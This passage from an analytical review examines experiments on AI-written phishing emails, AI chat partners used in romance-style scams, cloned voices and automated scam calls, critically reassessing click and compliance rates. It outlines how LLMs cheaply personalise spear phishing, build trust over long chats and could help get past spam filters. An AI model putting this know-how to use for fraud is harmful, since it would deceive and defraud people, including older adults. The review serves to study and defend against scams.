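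The experiments could understate the effect of a whole testing programme. The control groups got the same test emails and worked alongside trained colleagues, so comparing the groups would miss any increase in caution that they shared. Proofpoint, the vendor whose test emails and training pages UC San Diego Health used, accepts that the large controlled studies found "almost zero efficacy", but argues that the full picture is more nuanced. The training page itself adds little and wouldn't offset even a modest improvement in the lure, whereas the warnings in Lain and colleagues' study cut clicks by about two-thirds.

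### From clicks to passwords and personal details

Fewer people enter a login than click. In the university's tests that asked for a login, 3.0% of recipients entered one, about a quarter of the overall click rate. That ratio is approximate because the two figures cover different sets of emails.

In Lain and colleagues' study, by contrast, 73% of clicks led to what they call a dangerous action, such as entering a password or allowing an attached document to run code. That share overstates the true rate because, for the three emails with attachments, the company could detect a click only if the person also took the dangerous action. The company also didn't check whether passwords were real, so people who typed nonsense to see what would happen counted as victims.

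Neither employer tested whether employees would send money. The company planned an email impersonating its chief executive, as in business email compromise, but cancelled it after it caused confusion. Workplace tests therefore give little information about some of the costliest frauds on businesses. Employees also differ from the general public. They are mostly of working age, and they have good reason to open a message about their employer's vacation policy, a pretext that a scammer writing to strangers couldn't use.

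*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that took place outside work and tested more than clicks. Researchers invented a "US Retirement Protection Task Force" and contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 86. All were in a long-running study of ageing, but nobody told them about this experiment in advance. Each person got two letters and up to two phone calls about suspicious activity on their retirement benefits file, and the 223 with a known email address also got emails.

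| Result | People | Share of the 644 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a call or phoned the number in the letter | 203 | 31.5% |
| Engaged without scepticism or gave information ("conversion") | 106 | 16.4% |
| Gave personal information | about 77 | 12% |
| Gave the last four digits of their Social Security number | about 30 | about 5% |

The 16.4% includes people who talked to the caller without showing suspicion, and the caller never asked for a payment, so it is not the share who would have lost money. The 5% who gave part of their Social Security number are a better measure of serious risk. About half of those who answered a call counted as conversions, as did 12 of the 17 who phoned in themselves. Email was much less effective, with 8 clicks from 223 people.

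Yu and colleagues think actual scammers would succeed more often, since they apply pressure and pose as real agencies. Their participants were also unusually well educated. On the other hand, the participants had spent years in a health study, so they may have been more used to answering a caller's questions than most people are.

Even the 5% is hundreds of times higher, per call, than the rough survey-based estimate of one victim per 15,000 scam calls. The two figures measure different things, because giving a caller four digits is far from losing money. The experiment also used a live caller, letters sent in advance and a group of very old people, while many ordinary scam calls are recordings that go to anyone. Still, the gap shows how much more effective a patient, personal approach might be than mass calling. Participants who counted as conversions were no more likely than the others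 to say they had been defrauded before, which is a reason not to rely on self-reports to identify who is vulnerable.

### What happened to real spam

Workplace tests also bypass the spam filter. UC San Diego Health set up its email system to let the test messages through. When it got this setting wrong for two groups of staff, in different months, the system quarantined nearly all their test emails. The 12.7% click rate therefore does not account for filtering.

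Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a spam network in 2008, which let them follow real messages past the filters. Besides the pharmacy adverts, they tracked two campaigns that claimed to offer an electronic postcard and urged people to download a program to view it. The criminals' program took over the victim's computer. The researchers replaced it with a harmless one that only reported back when someone ran it.

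| Step | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visited the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Tried to buy, or ran the program | 28 | 316 | 225 |

One pharmacy email in 33,000 led to a visit, and one in 12.4 million led to an attempted purchase. The postcard emails succeeded more often, with about one in 265,000 leading someone to run the program, or one in 178,000 for the April Fool version. About 8% of visitors ran the program in both postcard campaigns, while only 0.3% of visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy anything. People may be much more willing to download something free than to pay, although the campaigns differed in other ways. The pharmacy emails were also closer to advertising than to deception, so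 the postcard emails are a better comparison for phishing.

Filters probably account for much of the difference between these rates and those in workplace tests. The researchers added their own test accounts to the spammers' mailing lists. At Gmail, about 7 in 100,000 of the pharmacy emails reached the inbox, and at Hotmail none did. Many other mail systems blocked far fewer, so nobody can calculate the click rate among people who actually saw the message. It must have been many times higher than one in 33,000, though. An AI system that helped spammers get past filters could therefore greatly increase the number of victims without making the messages more persuasive.

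Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and both spam and filters have changed since 2008. But their figures show how few buyers a bulk campaign needs. The 28 orders came to $2,731.88. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the network, so they estimated the whole pharmacy operation's sales at around $7,000 a day, or some $3.5 million over a year if it ran continuously. Hiring an outside spammer at the usual price of just under $80 per million emails would have cost more than $25,000, about ten times what the orders brought in. The researchers suspect that the network's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, since they could send the emails for much less.

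## Field tests of phishing emails written by AI

An LLM can look a person up on the web and write them an individual phishing email for about three cents. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested such emails on 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular security training. About one in ten of the people who got a personalised AI email clicked the link.

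A web search on each employee's email address found public information about 4,010 employees. For 3,310 of them, small open LLMs condensed the search results into a profile, picked a plausible outside sender and wrote an email, usually about an academic topic such as a conference or research collaboration. Another 100, chosen at random, got emails written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who used the same kind of information and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each person.

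Everyone else got one of two generic emails. A person wrote one, a password notice for the university's file-sharing service, modelled on an earlier training email. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, wrote the other, which invited staff to take a survey about internal communication.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Published click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
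| Spear phishing by a human | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by humans | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The AI's personalised emails did better than generic ones but much worse than the human expert's. With only 99 delivered emails, the expert's true rate could be from about 17 to 34%, but even the low end is well above the AI's 10%.

The expert's emails cost far more to produce than the AI emails. Each took seven minutes to write and 24% were clicked, so each click required almost half an hour of skilled work. The AI emails cost about $120 for all 4,010 people with public information, or roughly 30 cents per click, and most of that went to renting a graphics card for 50 hours. For a criminal with thousands of targets, generic emails are therefore a more realistic alternative to AI emails than expert-written ones.

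### How much personalisation adds

Czybik and colleagues write that AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of them work, gives the factor as three at the top of its summary, *AI Goes Phishing*, and as 2.4 further down. The detailed counts in the paper's appendix support a smaller factor of about 1.8.

The published rates have different denominators. The 10.0% rate for AI spear phishing is a share of emails sent, while the generic rates are shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the AI spear phishing rate is 10.4%, which slightly increases its lead.

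A bigger problem is that different people got the two kinds of email. Only people with public information about them could get spear phishing, but about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. People without public information clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails, compared with 5.9% for people with it. Some mailboxes in the group without public information may have been out of use, since a smaller share of the emails sent to that group arrived.

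The researchers had planned for this by sending generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people about whom public information was available, which allows a comparison between similar people.

| Comparison | AI spear phishing | Generic phishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates, all recipients | 10.0% | 3.9% | 2.5 |
| Delivered emails, all recipients | 10.4% | 3.9% | 2.6 |
| Delivered emails, only people with public information | 10.4% | 5.9% | 1.8 |

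The last row is the fairest comparison. Its rate for generic emails is based on only 32 clicks, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.5. The paper also gives a more exact factor of 2.74, but this matches the counts only if the spear phishing group includes the 100 emails that the human expert wrote.

Personalisation raised the click rate by about 4.5 percentage points, or 45 more clicks per 1,000 emails. At three cents an email, each extra click cost the attacker about 67 cents.

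Even the 1.8-fold difference may not be due to personalisation alone, because the emails also told different stories, and the choice of story mattered greatly at UC San Diego Health. Czybik and colleagues compared thousands of individual emails about conferences and collaborations with two generic ones, a password notice and an AI-written survey invitation. Staff had seen something like the password notice before. Among people with public information, the survey invitation had a 6.8% success rate. The spear phishing did only 1.5 times as well, a difference that could be due to chance. A cleaner test would send some people a personalised conference invitation and others the same invitation without the personal details.

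The university also warned its staff a week before the first email, when it announced a phishing exercise, sent out training material and told people to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues think click rates would be higher without a warning, and cite an earlier experiment in which they were. But the rates for generic emails would probably be higher too, so this doesn't show that the ratio would be larger.

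The university had set its commercial spam filter to let the emails through, so filtering did not affect these results. When the researchers did run 3,949 emails through the filter, it flagged only one. They note that a filter could still have caught the campaign once it learned the sender names, which the emails reused. As with the spam of 2008, a criminal who can keep changing senders might gain more from getting past the filter than from a higher click rate.

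### When personal details help

The researchers split recipients into three equal groups by the length of their profiles. The group with the longest profiles, who had the most public information, was the least likely to click on the AI's personalised emails.

| Length of profile | AI spear phishing | Generic phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 5.5% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 6.6% |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.5% |

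Personalisation barely raised the click rate among people with long profiles. General caution doesn't seem to explain this, because they clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did. However, each group's click rate for generic emails is based on only 10 to 12 clicks.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the LLMs, which they say paraphrased more and drifted further from the person's actual interests when given a long profile, making the email less specific. But the differences they measured were small. The typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile, compared with 18% for the shorter ones. Another possibility is that academics with long public profiles already get many unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to ignore them.

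A survey of US workers gives some support to the idea that poorly chosen details backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write phishing emails to 180 people, using facts each person had supplied about their job. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace. The next level added the person's name and job title, the third their duties, and the fourth a coworker and a shared project.

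The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level of detail in the email, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. If 10% of people would open the link in the least detailed email, about 19% would open it in the most detailed one. Participants found details believable when they matched their normal work. Wrong or vague details made them suspicious, as did requests through an unusual channel.

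Everyone in the survey knew that the emails were simulated phishing, so the answers show only what people said they would do. The same limit applies to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), in which participants rated emails that AI wrote using social media posts as less suspicious than samples of real phishing. Participants were less suspicious of AI emails that seemed more personal.

More capable models may make fewer of the mistakes that reveal an email as phishing, so they may make better use of a long profile of the target. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the small models in their main test. They didn't measure whether better profiles led to more clicks.

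### A smaller test in which AI matched human experts

Over half of the recipients clicked on AI-written emails in a 2024 experiment with 101 volunteers. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited them mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered a five-dollar gift card or donation. The volunteers stated their university and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers then assigned them at random to four groups:

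- A control group got a lightly edited spam email about a research workshop, and 12% clicked.
- A second group got an email by human experts offering a place on a research project, and 54% clicked.
- A third got emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, and 54% clicked.
- The last group got AI emails that the researchers had checked and sometimes improved, and 56% clicked.

Each group had only about 25 people, so a rate of 54% has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. The gap between the AI emails and the control email is too large to be due to chance. The tie between the AI emails and those written by human experts is much less certain, since these results would be unsurprising even if one were really 25 points better than the other.

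The human experts sent the same email to all 24 people in their group, but a formatting mistake in 11 of the copies turned a large block of text into a link. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but if the mistake did attract clicks, the experts' tie with the AI emails overstates how well their intended email worked.

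This makes the experiment hard to compare with the one at TU Braunschweig, where the expert wrote a separate email for each person and clearly beat the AI. The experiments also used different models. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best available in 2024, while Czybik and colleagues used small models that run on a single graphics card.

The shared email offered research work, which suits almost any student, and it did as well as emails that mentioned a person's own projects. This also suggests that personal details weren't the main reason people clicked. About 40% of the volunteers in the AI groups said personalisation made them trust the email, so the details may have helped some of them. But much of the gap between the 12% and 54% click rates could come from replacing a dubious paid workshop with an attractive opportunity.

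The AI system found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets and identified the wrong person for 4%. Each email cost about four cents, close to the three cents at TU Braunschweig. The researchers also did the same work by hand for four people, which took about 34 minutes per person. Checking and correcting an AI email took under three minutes and raised the click rate by only two percentage points, a difference far too small to detect in groups of this size.

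Others have since repeated these results as if they applied to phishing in general. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* quotes the software company Kaseya as saying that AI-generated phishing emails have a 54% click rate, against 12% for standard ones. Those are the same figures Heiding and colleagues got from about 50 university volunteers.

### AI as a defence against phishing

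Heiding and colleagues also tested whether LLMs could recognise phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones, and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. An answer of 50% or more counted as a detection.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI emails sent to the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |
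| Phishing by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

The remaining 250 emails were written by AI and addressed to invented people. Claude flagged all or nearly all of these as well, and caught 97.25% of the phishing emails overall. GPT-4o missed most of the AI-written emails.

The test was probably easier than real filtering. One tool, using one set of instructions, produced 301 of the 363 phishing emails, so those emails may have shared features that a criminal's emails would lack. Criminals could also check their drafts with the same model and rewrite any it flags.

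The sample of 18 legitimate emails is too small to show how often Claude raises false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 10% of legitimate emails would still have about a one in seven chance of flagging none of the 18. False alarms matter because most email is legitimate. If 100 of every 10,000 emails are phishing, a filter that catches 97 of them but also flags 1% of the rest would raise 99 false alarms, so about half of its warnings would be wrong.

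Still, Claude's result shows that well-written phishing can contain signs that an ordinary filter overlooks. Claude often cited the sender's address and other sender details, which also made the volunteers most suspicious. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening 1,000 emails with newer models would cost three to nine dollars. That is less per email than writing a personalised phishing email, but a defender also has to screen all the legitimate email.

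### The Reuters test with older volunteers

In 2025, Reuters journalists worked with Fred Heiding to test AI-written phishing emails on 108 older people in California. The volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a computer club, and had agreed to take part in a study about emails. The reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails, such as ones about a made-up charity or a discount scheme, and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive.

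About 11% of the volunteers clicked, but most volunteers got more than one email, so the rate per email was lower. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports 12 successes from 268 emails, or 4.5%. For comparison, the Reuters article, which Carrier Management republished, mentions that 5.8% of the test emails Proofpoint's clients sent to their staff in 2024 succeeded. That figure is also per email, so it should be compared with the 4.5%.

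The test showed that ordinary chatbots could write emails that some older people click on, even without much personal detail. One man who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said he didn't really need the discount on offer and couldn't explain why he had followed the link. No one in the test got a human-written email, so the results can't show whether AI made any difference.

It is unclear which way any bias runs. Heiding and Lermen suggest that volunteers who knew they were in a study about emails, and got several within a few days, may have been unusually careful. But people who have agreed to receive emails from strangers may be more willing to open them. Choosing the nine most promising emails probably raised the rate, as Reuters acknowledges, though a criminal would choose the same way.

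### Hoxhunt's claim that AI has overtaken human experts

The longest-running comparison comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. Its *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) reports that AI was 31% less effective in 2023 than the company's red teams, experts who write simulated attacks for its customers, and 24% more effective by March 2025.

| Round | Clicked on AI emails | Clicked on human emails | AI relative to humans |
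|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 10% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% higher |

Between 2023 and 2025, the click rate for AI-written phishing emails fell slightly, but the rate for emails written by human experts fell by almost half, so AI overtook the experts. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) takes the larger drop as a sign that Hoxhunt's users got better at spotting human-written phishing. Alternatively, the experts might have written weaker emails, or Hoxhunt's mix of users might have changed.

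Hoxhunt warns against comparing its 2023 click rates with later ones, because it changed its method. In 2023, ChatGPT and the experts wrote emails from the same single prompt. From 2024, Hoxhunt used an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps, and gave it information such as each user's role and country. Hoxhunt also had the agent improve attacks that humans had written, so the later results partly reflect human work.

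The change from November 2024 to March 2025 is better evidence of progress. The AI's rate rose by about a third while the human rate barely moved, and each round included 70,000 emails from the agent, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Hoxhunt kept refining the agent's instructions and models between the rounds. But the company doesn't describe assigning users randomly to AI or human emails, so the users or the stories in the emails may have differed. It also has an interest in the result because it now sells training that uses the agent.

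Hoxhunt sums up the series as a "55% improvement", which adds the 31% by which AI first trailed the experts to the 24% by which it finally led them. In absolute terms, AI's final lead was about half a percentage point, or 5 more clicks per 1,000 emails.

In other early tests, people also clicked more often on emails written by humans. In 2023, IBM's security team found click rates of 14% for a human-written email and 11% for an AI-written one, according to SecurityWeek. In an earlier experiment by Heiding's team with 112 participants, emails written by GPT-4 got click rates of up to 44%, while those written by humans using psychological techniques got up to 79%. AI has probably improved relative to human writers since then, but the tests differ too much to say how fast.

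### Why click rates range from under 3% to 54%

| Test | Recipients | AI-written emails | Click rate | Human-written comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoxhunt, March 2025 | Users of its training | Adapted to role and country | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Czybik and colleagues | University staff, warned | Generic | 3.7% | 4.1% (generic) |
| Heiding and Lermen | Older volunteers | Generic, hand-picked | 4.5% per email, 11% per person | None |
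| Czybik and colleagues | University staff, warned | Spear phishing | 10.4% | 24.2% (spear phishing) |
| Heiding and colleagues | University volunteers | Spear phishing | 54% | 54% (one shared email) |

Much of this range has little to do with AI. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, 12% of recipients clicked even on the edited spam email, about twice the 5.9% for generic emails to comparable staff at TU Braunschweig. Heiding's volunteers had signed up to receive emails and had told the researchers their field of study. The Braunschweig staff had just been told to expect phishing, and Hoxhunt's users regularly practise spotting it.

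The rest of the gap between 10% and 54% comes from a larger effect of the AI emails. In Heiding and colleagues' experiment, they got nearly five times as many clicks as the control email, compared with 1.8 times at TU Braunschweig. Better models and more reliable information about each person may explain part of this difference. Heiding and colleagues' control email was also weak, since it asked people to pay for a workshop.

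Click rates can also be high among people who didn't volunteer. Czybik and colleagues cite a test by Weinz and colleagues in which AI-written emails had click rates above 30% at some small companies. The vacation email at UC San Diego Health, which was written without AI, had a similar rate. Readers can learn little about AI's effect from a single click rate unless similar people received a comparable human-written email at the same time.

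By that standard, the best estimate comes from TU Braunschweig, where cheap personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8. There is no sign that AI writes better generic emails than humans do. At TU Braunschweig, AI-written and human-written generic emails got almost the same click rate, although they told different stories. Czybik and colleagues also cite another university test, with 9,129 participants, in which AI-written emails made to look like internal messages did about as well as human-written ones.

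The AI-written emails in these tests all came from models from 2025 or earlier. Even Francia and colleagues' survey, published in September 2026, used GPT-4o. The human expert's result at TU Braunschweig gives some idea of what better models could add. The expert got a 24% click rate from the same kind of information the AI had, so a model that wrote equally well would more than double the AI's click rate without learning anything new about its targets. Czybik and colleagues treat 24% as an upper bound for more advanced models, but such models could exceed it, because the expert spent only seven minutes on each email and a model could spend far longer at little cost.

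## Experiments with long conversations and cloned voices

A phishing email depends on one quick decision by the recipient, but many of the costliest scams depend on dozens. In romance-baiting, a scammer befriends the victim over weeks of text messages and then steers them into a fake investment. The first message only has to get a reply, but after that the scammer must remember what the victim has said, calm their doubts and seem to care about them. A phone scam may take only minutes, but the caller has to respond at once to whatever the target says, and the target has little time to think.

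Click rates in email tests don't measure how well an LLM can keep someone company for a month or sound believable on the phone, and it could be much better or worse at these than at writing emails. Researchers have therefore also tested AI in long chats and phone calls. These experiments are more artificial than email tests, partly because ethics boards would not let researchers take strangers' savings.

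### A week of chatting with a person and an AI

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, had 22 volunteers text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human. One partner was a university staff member, and the other was an AI agent that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the chat platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for a fake investment platform.

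In questionnaires afterwards, the volunteers reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 times in 1,000. The evidence for a gap was strongest for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and weaker for how reliable the partner seemed (p = 0.076).

The AI and the human each asked the same 22 people to install an app. Ten (46%) installed the AI's app and four (18%) installed the human's. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's rate significantly higher, but they report no statistical test for it in their main text. The strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, chance would produce it about 18% of the time. The result on trust is therefore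 firmer than the result on installing apps.

The choice of human partners probably favoured the AI. They were staff with six hours of training, while real scammers may have months of practice and, if criminals hold them by force, may be desperate to succeed. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, which doesn't match the paper's account. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) goes further and treats 46% against 18% as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators, but the experiment can't show that because no actual scammer took part. The bias may be smaller than it looks, though, because real scammers often handle dozens of chats at once and may give each victim less attention than these staff did.

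The AI's constant attention may explain much of its lead. Volunteers sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI and the rest to the human. The AI replied within minutes and restarted the conversation after long silences. One volunteer called it "almost addictive". The extra conversation may have built trust or resulted from it. Either way, criminals using AI would have the same constant availability, so it doesn't weaken the result.

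The human recommended a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, each with a different pretext. It is hard to say which partner this favoured, because some people who would never install a game might try a productivity app, and others the reverse. The choice of story made a large difference in the email tests, so a different app could easily account for six installations. Swapping the apps for half of the volunteers would have controlled for this.

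Ten of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for lack of time or interest. Because each participant was paired with both the AI and the human, the withdrawals gave neither an obvious advantage. They probably raised both rates, since people who enjoy chatting with strangers are more likely to stay for the whole week. If the ten who left had all refused both apps, the rates would be 31% for the AI and 12.5% for the human.

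No money was at stake, which also affects both rates. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings, and Gressel and colleagues say the 46% doesn't predict financial losses. It is unclear whether the AI would keep its lead if money were involved. On the other hand, a week is short for this kind of scam, and most of the volunteers had university degrees and may have been warier online than typical victims.

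The experiment shows that an AI agent could keep up a friendship for a week with people who believed it was human, and that they trusted it more than they trusted briefly trained amateurs.

### How well people recognise cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service, using only two recorded responses from each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. For two different people with similar voices, the typical listener said yes 11% of the time.

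Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They mistook 39.2% of the clones for real voices and 32.6% of the real voices for fakes.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found even less difference between clones and real voices, in separate experiments with 50 British listeners each. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) used an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgements about speech from 138 systems.

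| Test | Listeners | AI voices judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones mixed with generic AI voices | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 1,768 | 29% | 64% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial systems | 1,768 | 39% | 64% |

Müller and Choong's players did better partly because many of the 138 systems use older methods, whose output is easier to recognize as fake. Players also learned after each clip whether they were right, which helped them improve. Lavan and colleagues made the task harder by removing breaths and hesitations from every recording, including the real ones.

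Players in the new study caught 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as the 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game. But they were more suspicious of real people, recognising real speech as real only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong think this loss of trust may be a bigger threat than the deception itself.

It also makes listening a poor defence against scams. Suppose one in every 1,000 calls that sound like a relative comes from a clone, and someone judges them as accurately as these players judged clips. They would wrongly suspect about 360 of the 999 real calls and have a 71% chance of catching the clone. That is around 500 false alarms for every clone caught, and few people would keep hanging up on relatives after so many.

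A cloned voice could be harder or easier to detect on a real call than in these tests. The listeners knew that some voices might be fake and had no distractions, while someone who has just heard that their son is in jail is preoccupied with the news. But most of the clips were short and scripted, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted speech more accurately. They suggest that anyone with doubts should ask the caller open-ended questions.

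Listeners did worse in a small test with scam scripts, reported in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers played 16 openings of scam calls to 22 Americans, half in human voices and half in AI voices that weren't copies of a particular person. Listeners got 37.5% right, which the researchers describe as below chance, but the score is low partly because "unsure" answers counted as wrong. In a separate sensitivity analysis, which is more informative, listeners showed almost no ability to tell the human and AI voices apart.

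All these listeners heard strangers, whereas a family-emergency scam imitates someone the target knows well. Familiarity could help the scammer or the target. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people often recognised whose voice a clone was meant to be, but they also compared it with their memory of the real person, which can make flaws stand out. The closest test of the scam is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025). Fourteen people, in seven pairs of relatives or friends, took part in scam calls that used one partner's cloned voice and appeared to come from a trusted number. The researchers found the calls highly persuasive, but seven pairs were too few to estimate a success rate. The participants' best idea for a defence was a family codeword.

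### What people told an AI caller

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which an AI system phoned 240 paid volunteers to test what people disclose on a live call. Each volunteer played a secretary at an invented company, with a sheet of information about it, and took three calls. Two callers were harmless, such as a courier asking for the address. The other tried to get the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or Social Security number. The volunteers didn't know beforehand that the callers were AI.

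The researchers split the volunteers into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the one before.

| What the volunteers heard beforehand | Gave the information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| The same, with examples such as passwords | 23 of 60 | 38% |
| The same, and phone scammers have already attacked the company | 20 of 60 | 33% |

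The caller got what it asked for from 124 people (52%). In three groups of 80, 49 people gave their phone number, 40 their Social Security number and 35 their password. Warnings more than halved the rate, a much larger effect than most workplace phishing training has achieved. But these volunteers heard the warning minutes before the call, while employees may get theirs months before an attack.

The 52% figure is a poor guide to how often such calls would work on real targets, because the volunteers had nothing to lose and their task was to help callers. In Yu and colleagues' experiment with very old people, only about 5% gave a human caller part of their real Social Security number. The two groups differ in many ways, but the tenfold gap suggests that people guard their own details far more carefully than invented ones. Figueiredo and colleagues also didn't test human callers, so we can't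 tell from their experiment whether the AI did better or worse than a person would have.

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger study that does include human voices. The researchers gave 4,100 US adults recordings or transcripts of scam calls and asked how they would respond. Across five types of scam, 16.5% said they would comply. For calls about a relative in distress, up to 36% said they would or might. Listeners rated the best AI voices about as highly as human ones, and sometimes slightly higher. The researchers conclude that the main danger today is the low cost of automated calls rather than superhuman persuasion.

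These answers are about an imagined situation. Someone who hears a recording can't question the caller, feels little of the panic of a real call and risks no money. They may also overestimate their own caution. The comparison between voices is more useful than the 16.5%, because these distortions should affect AI and human recordings to a similar degree.

### Noticing a fake and refusing its request

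Many people in these experiments suspected or recognised an AI and complied anyway. After Figueiredo and colleagues revealed that the callers were AI, 82% of the volunteers said they had realised it immediately or after a few exchanges. About 43 had not, so even if all of them gave the caller the information, at least 81 of the 124 people who did so said they had spotted the AI early.

Some of them may have exaggerated, since it is easy to claim to have known after being told the answer. Others may have worked it out during a later call. An artificial voice also isn't proof of fraud, because honest companies use automated callers too, so a secretary could correctly conclude that the caller is a machine and still read out the number.

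When Gressel and colleagues revealed after the week-long chats that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Guessing would give about 11. Some had been suspicious during the week, but nearly all of them had decided that their partner was human. One had asked outright whether the partner was using AI to reply, and accepted the explanation. The chats apparently contained signs that the partner was an AI, but these didn't stop people from trusting it.

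People can refuse a caller's request without spotting a fake, so a rule of refusing or deferring such requests works equally well against a human scammer and a perfect clone. Of the 116 volunteers who didn't give the information to the caller in Figueiredo and colleagues' study, 61 refused outright and 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email.

Volunteers who found the AI's voice more realistic were somewhat more likely to give it information, though the correlation was weak (about 0.2). Heiding and colleagues found that the caller's persuasiveness predicted compliance best. Their summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, adds that this held whether people thought the caller was an AI or a human.

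How much a better voice would help a scammer probably depends on the story the scammer tells. Suppose 20% of people comply with a supposed bank employee who sounds human and 15% with one who sounds like an AI. If better software raises the share of calls that pass as human from 60% to 90%, compliance rises only from 18% to 19.5%. But when a scammer clones a daughter's voice to ask for bail money, a parent who hears that the voice is fake no longer believes the story. If 20% of parents who are fooled pay and nobody else does, the same improvement raises payments from 12% to 18%. Detection rates therefore matter most for scams that imitate someone the target knows, and researchers have tested those scams least.

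### The steps before and after the conversation

These experiments test whether people come to trust a scammer and then do as they are asked, which email tests miss. They don't test whether people would respond in the first place, because Gressel and colleagues' volunteers had agreed to chat every day and Figueiredo and colleagues' volunteers were waiting for a call. Most real targets never reply to the text or answer the phone.

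The number of people who keep chatting could change the result. Suppose a human scammer gets 10 of every 10,000 strangers to chat for a week, and 18% of them, an average of 1.8 people, then do what the scammer asks. An AI that kept the same 10 people chatting and succeeded with 46% of them would persuade 4.6. If its opening messages were worse and only 3 people stayed for the week, it would persuade about 1.4. An AI could also do better than the human at both steps, or make up for a lower success rate by contacting far more people. No experiment has followed the same targets from the first message to the final request.

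These tests also omit the later steps of a scam, since nobody could lose money and no bank could stop a payment. The AI systems are also dated. Figueiredo and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and volunteers complained that it paused too long before answering and talked over them. Newer voice systems may have fewer of these faults, which would make the calls more realistic. But realism was only weakly linked to compliance, which suggests that this improvement alone wouldn't raise the success rate much.

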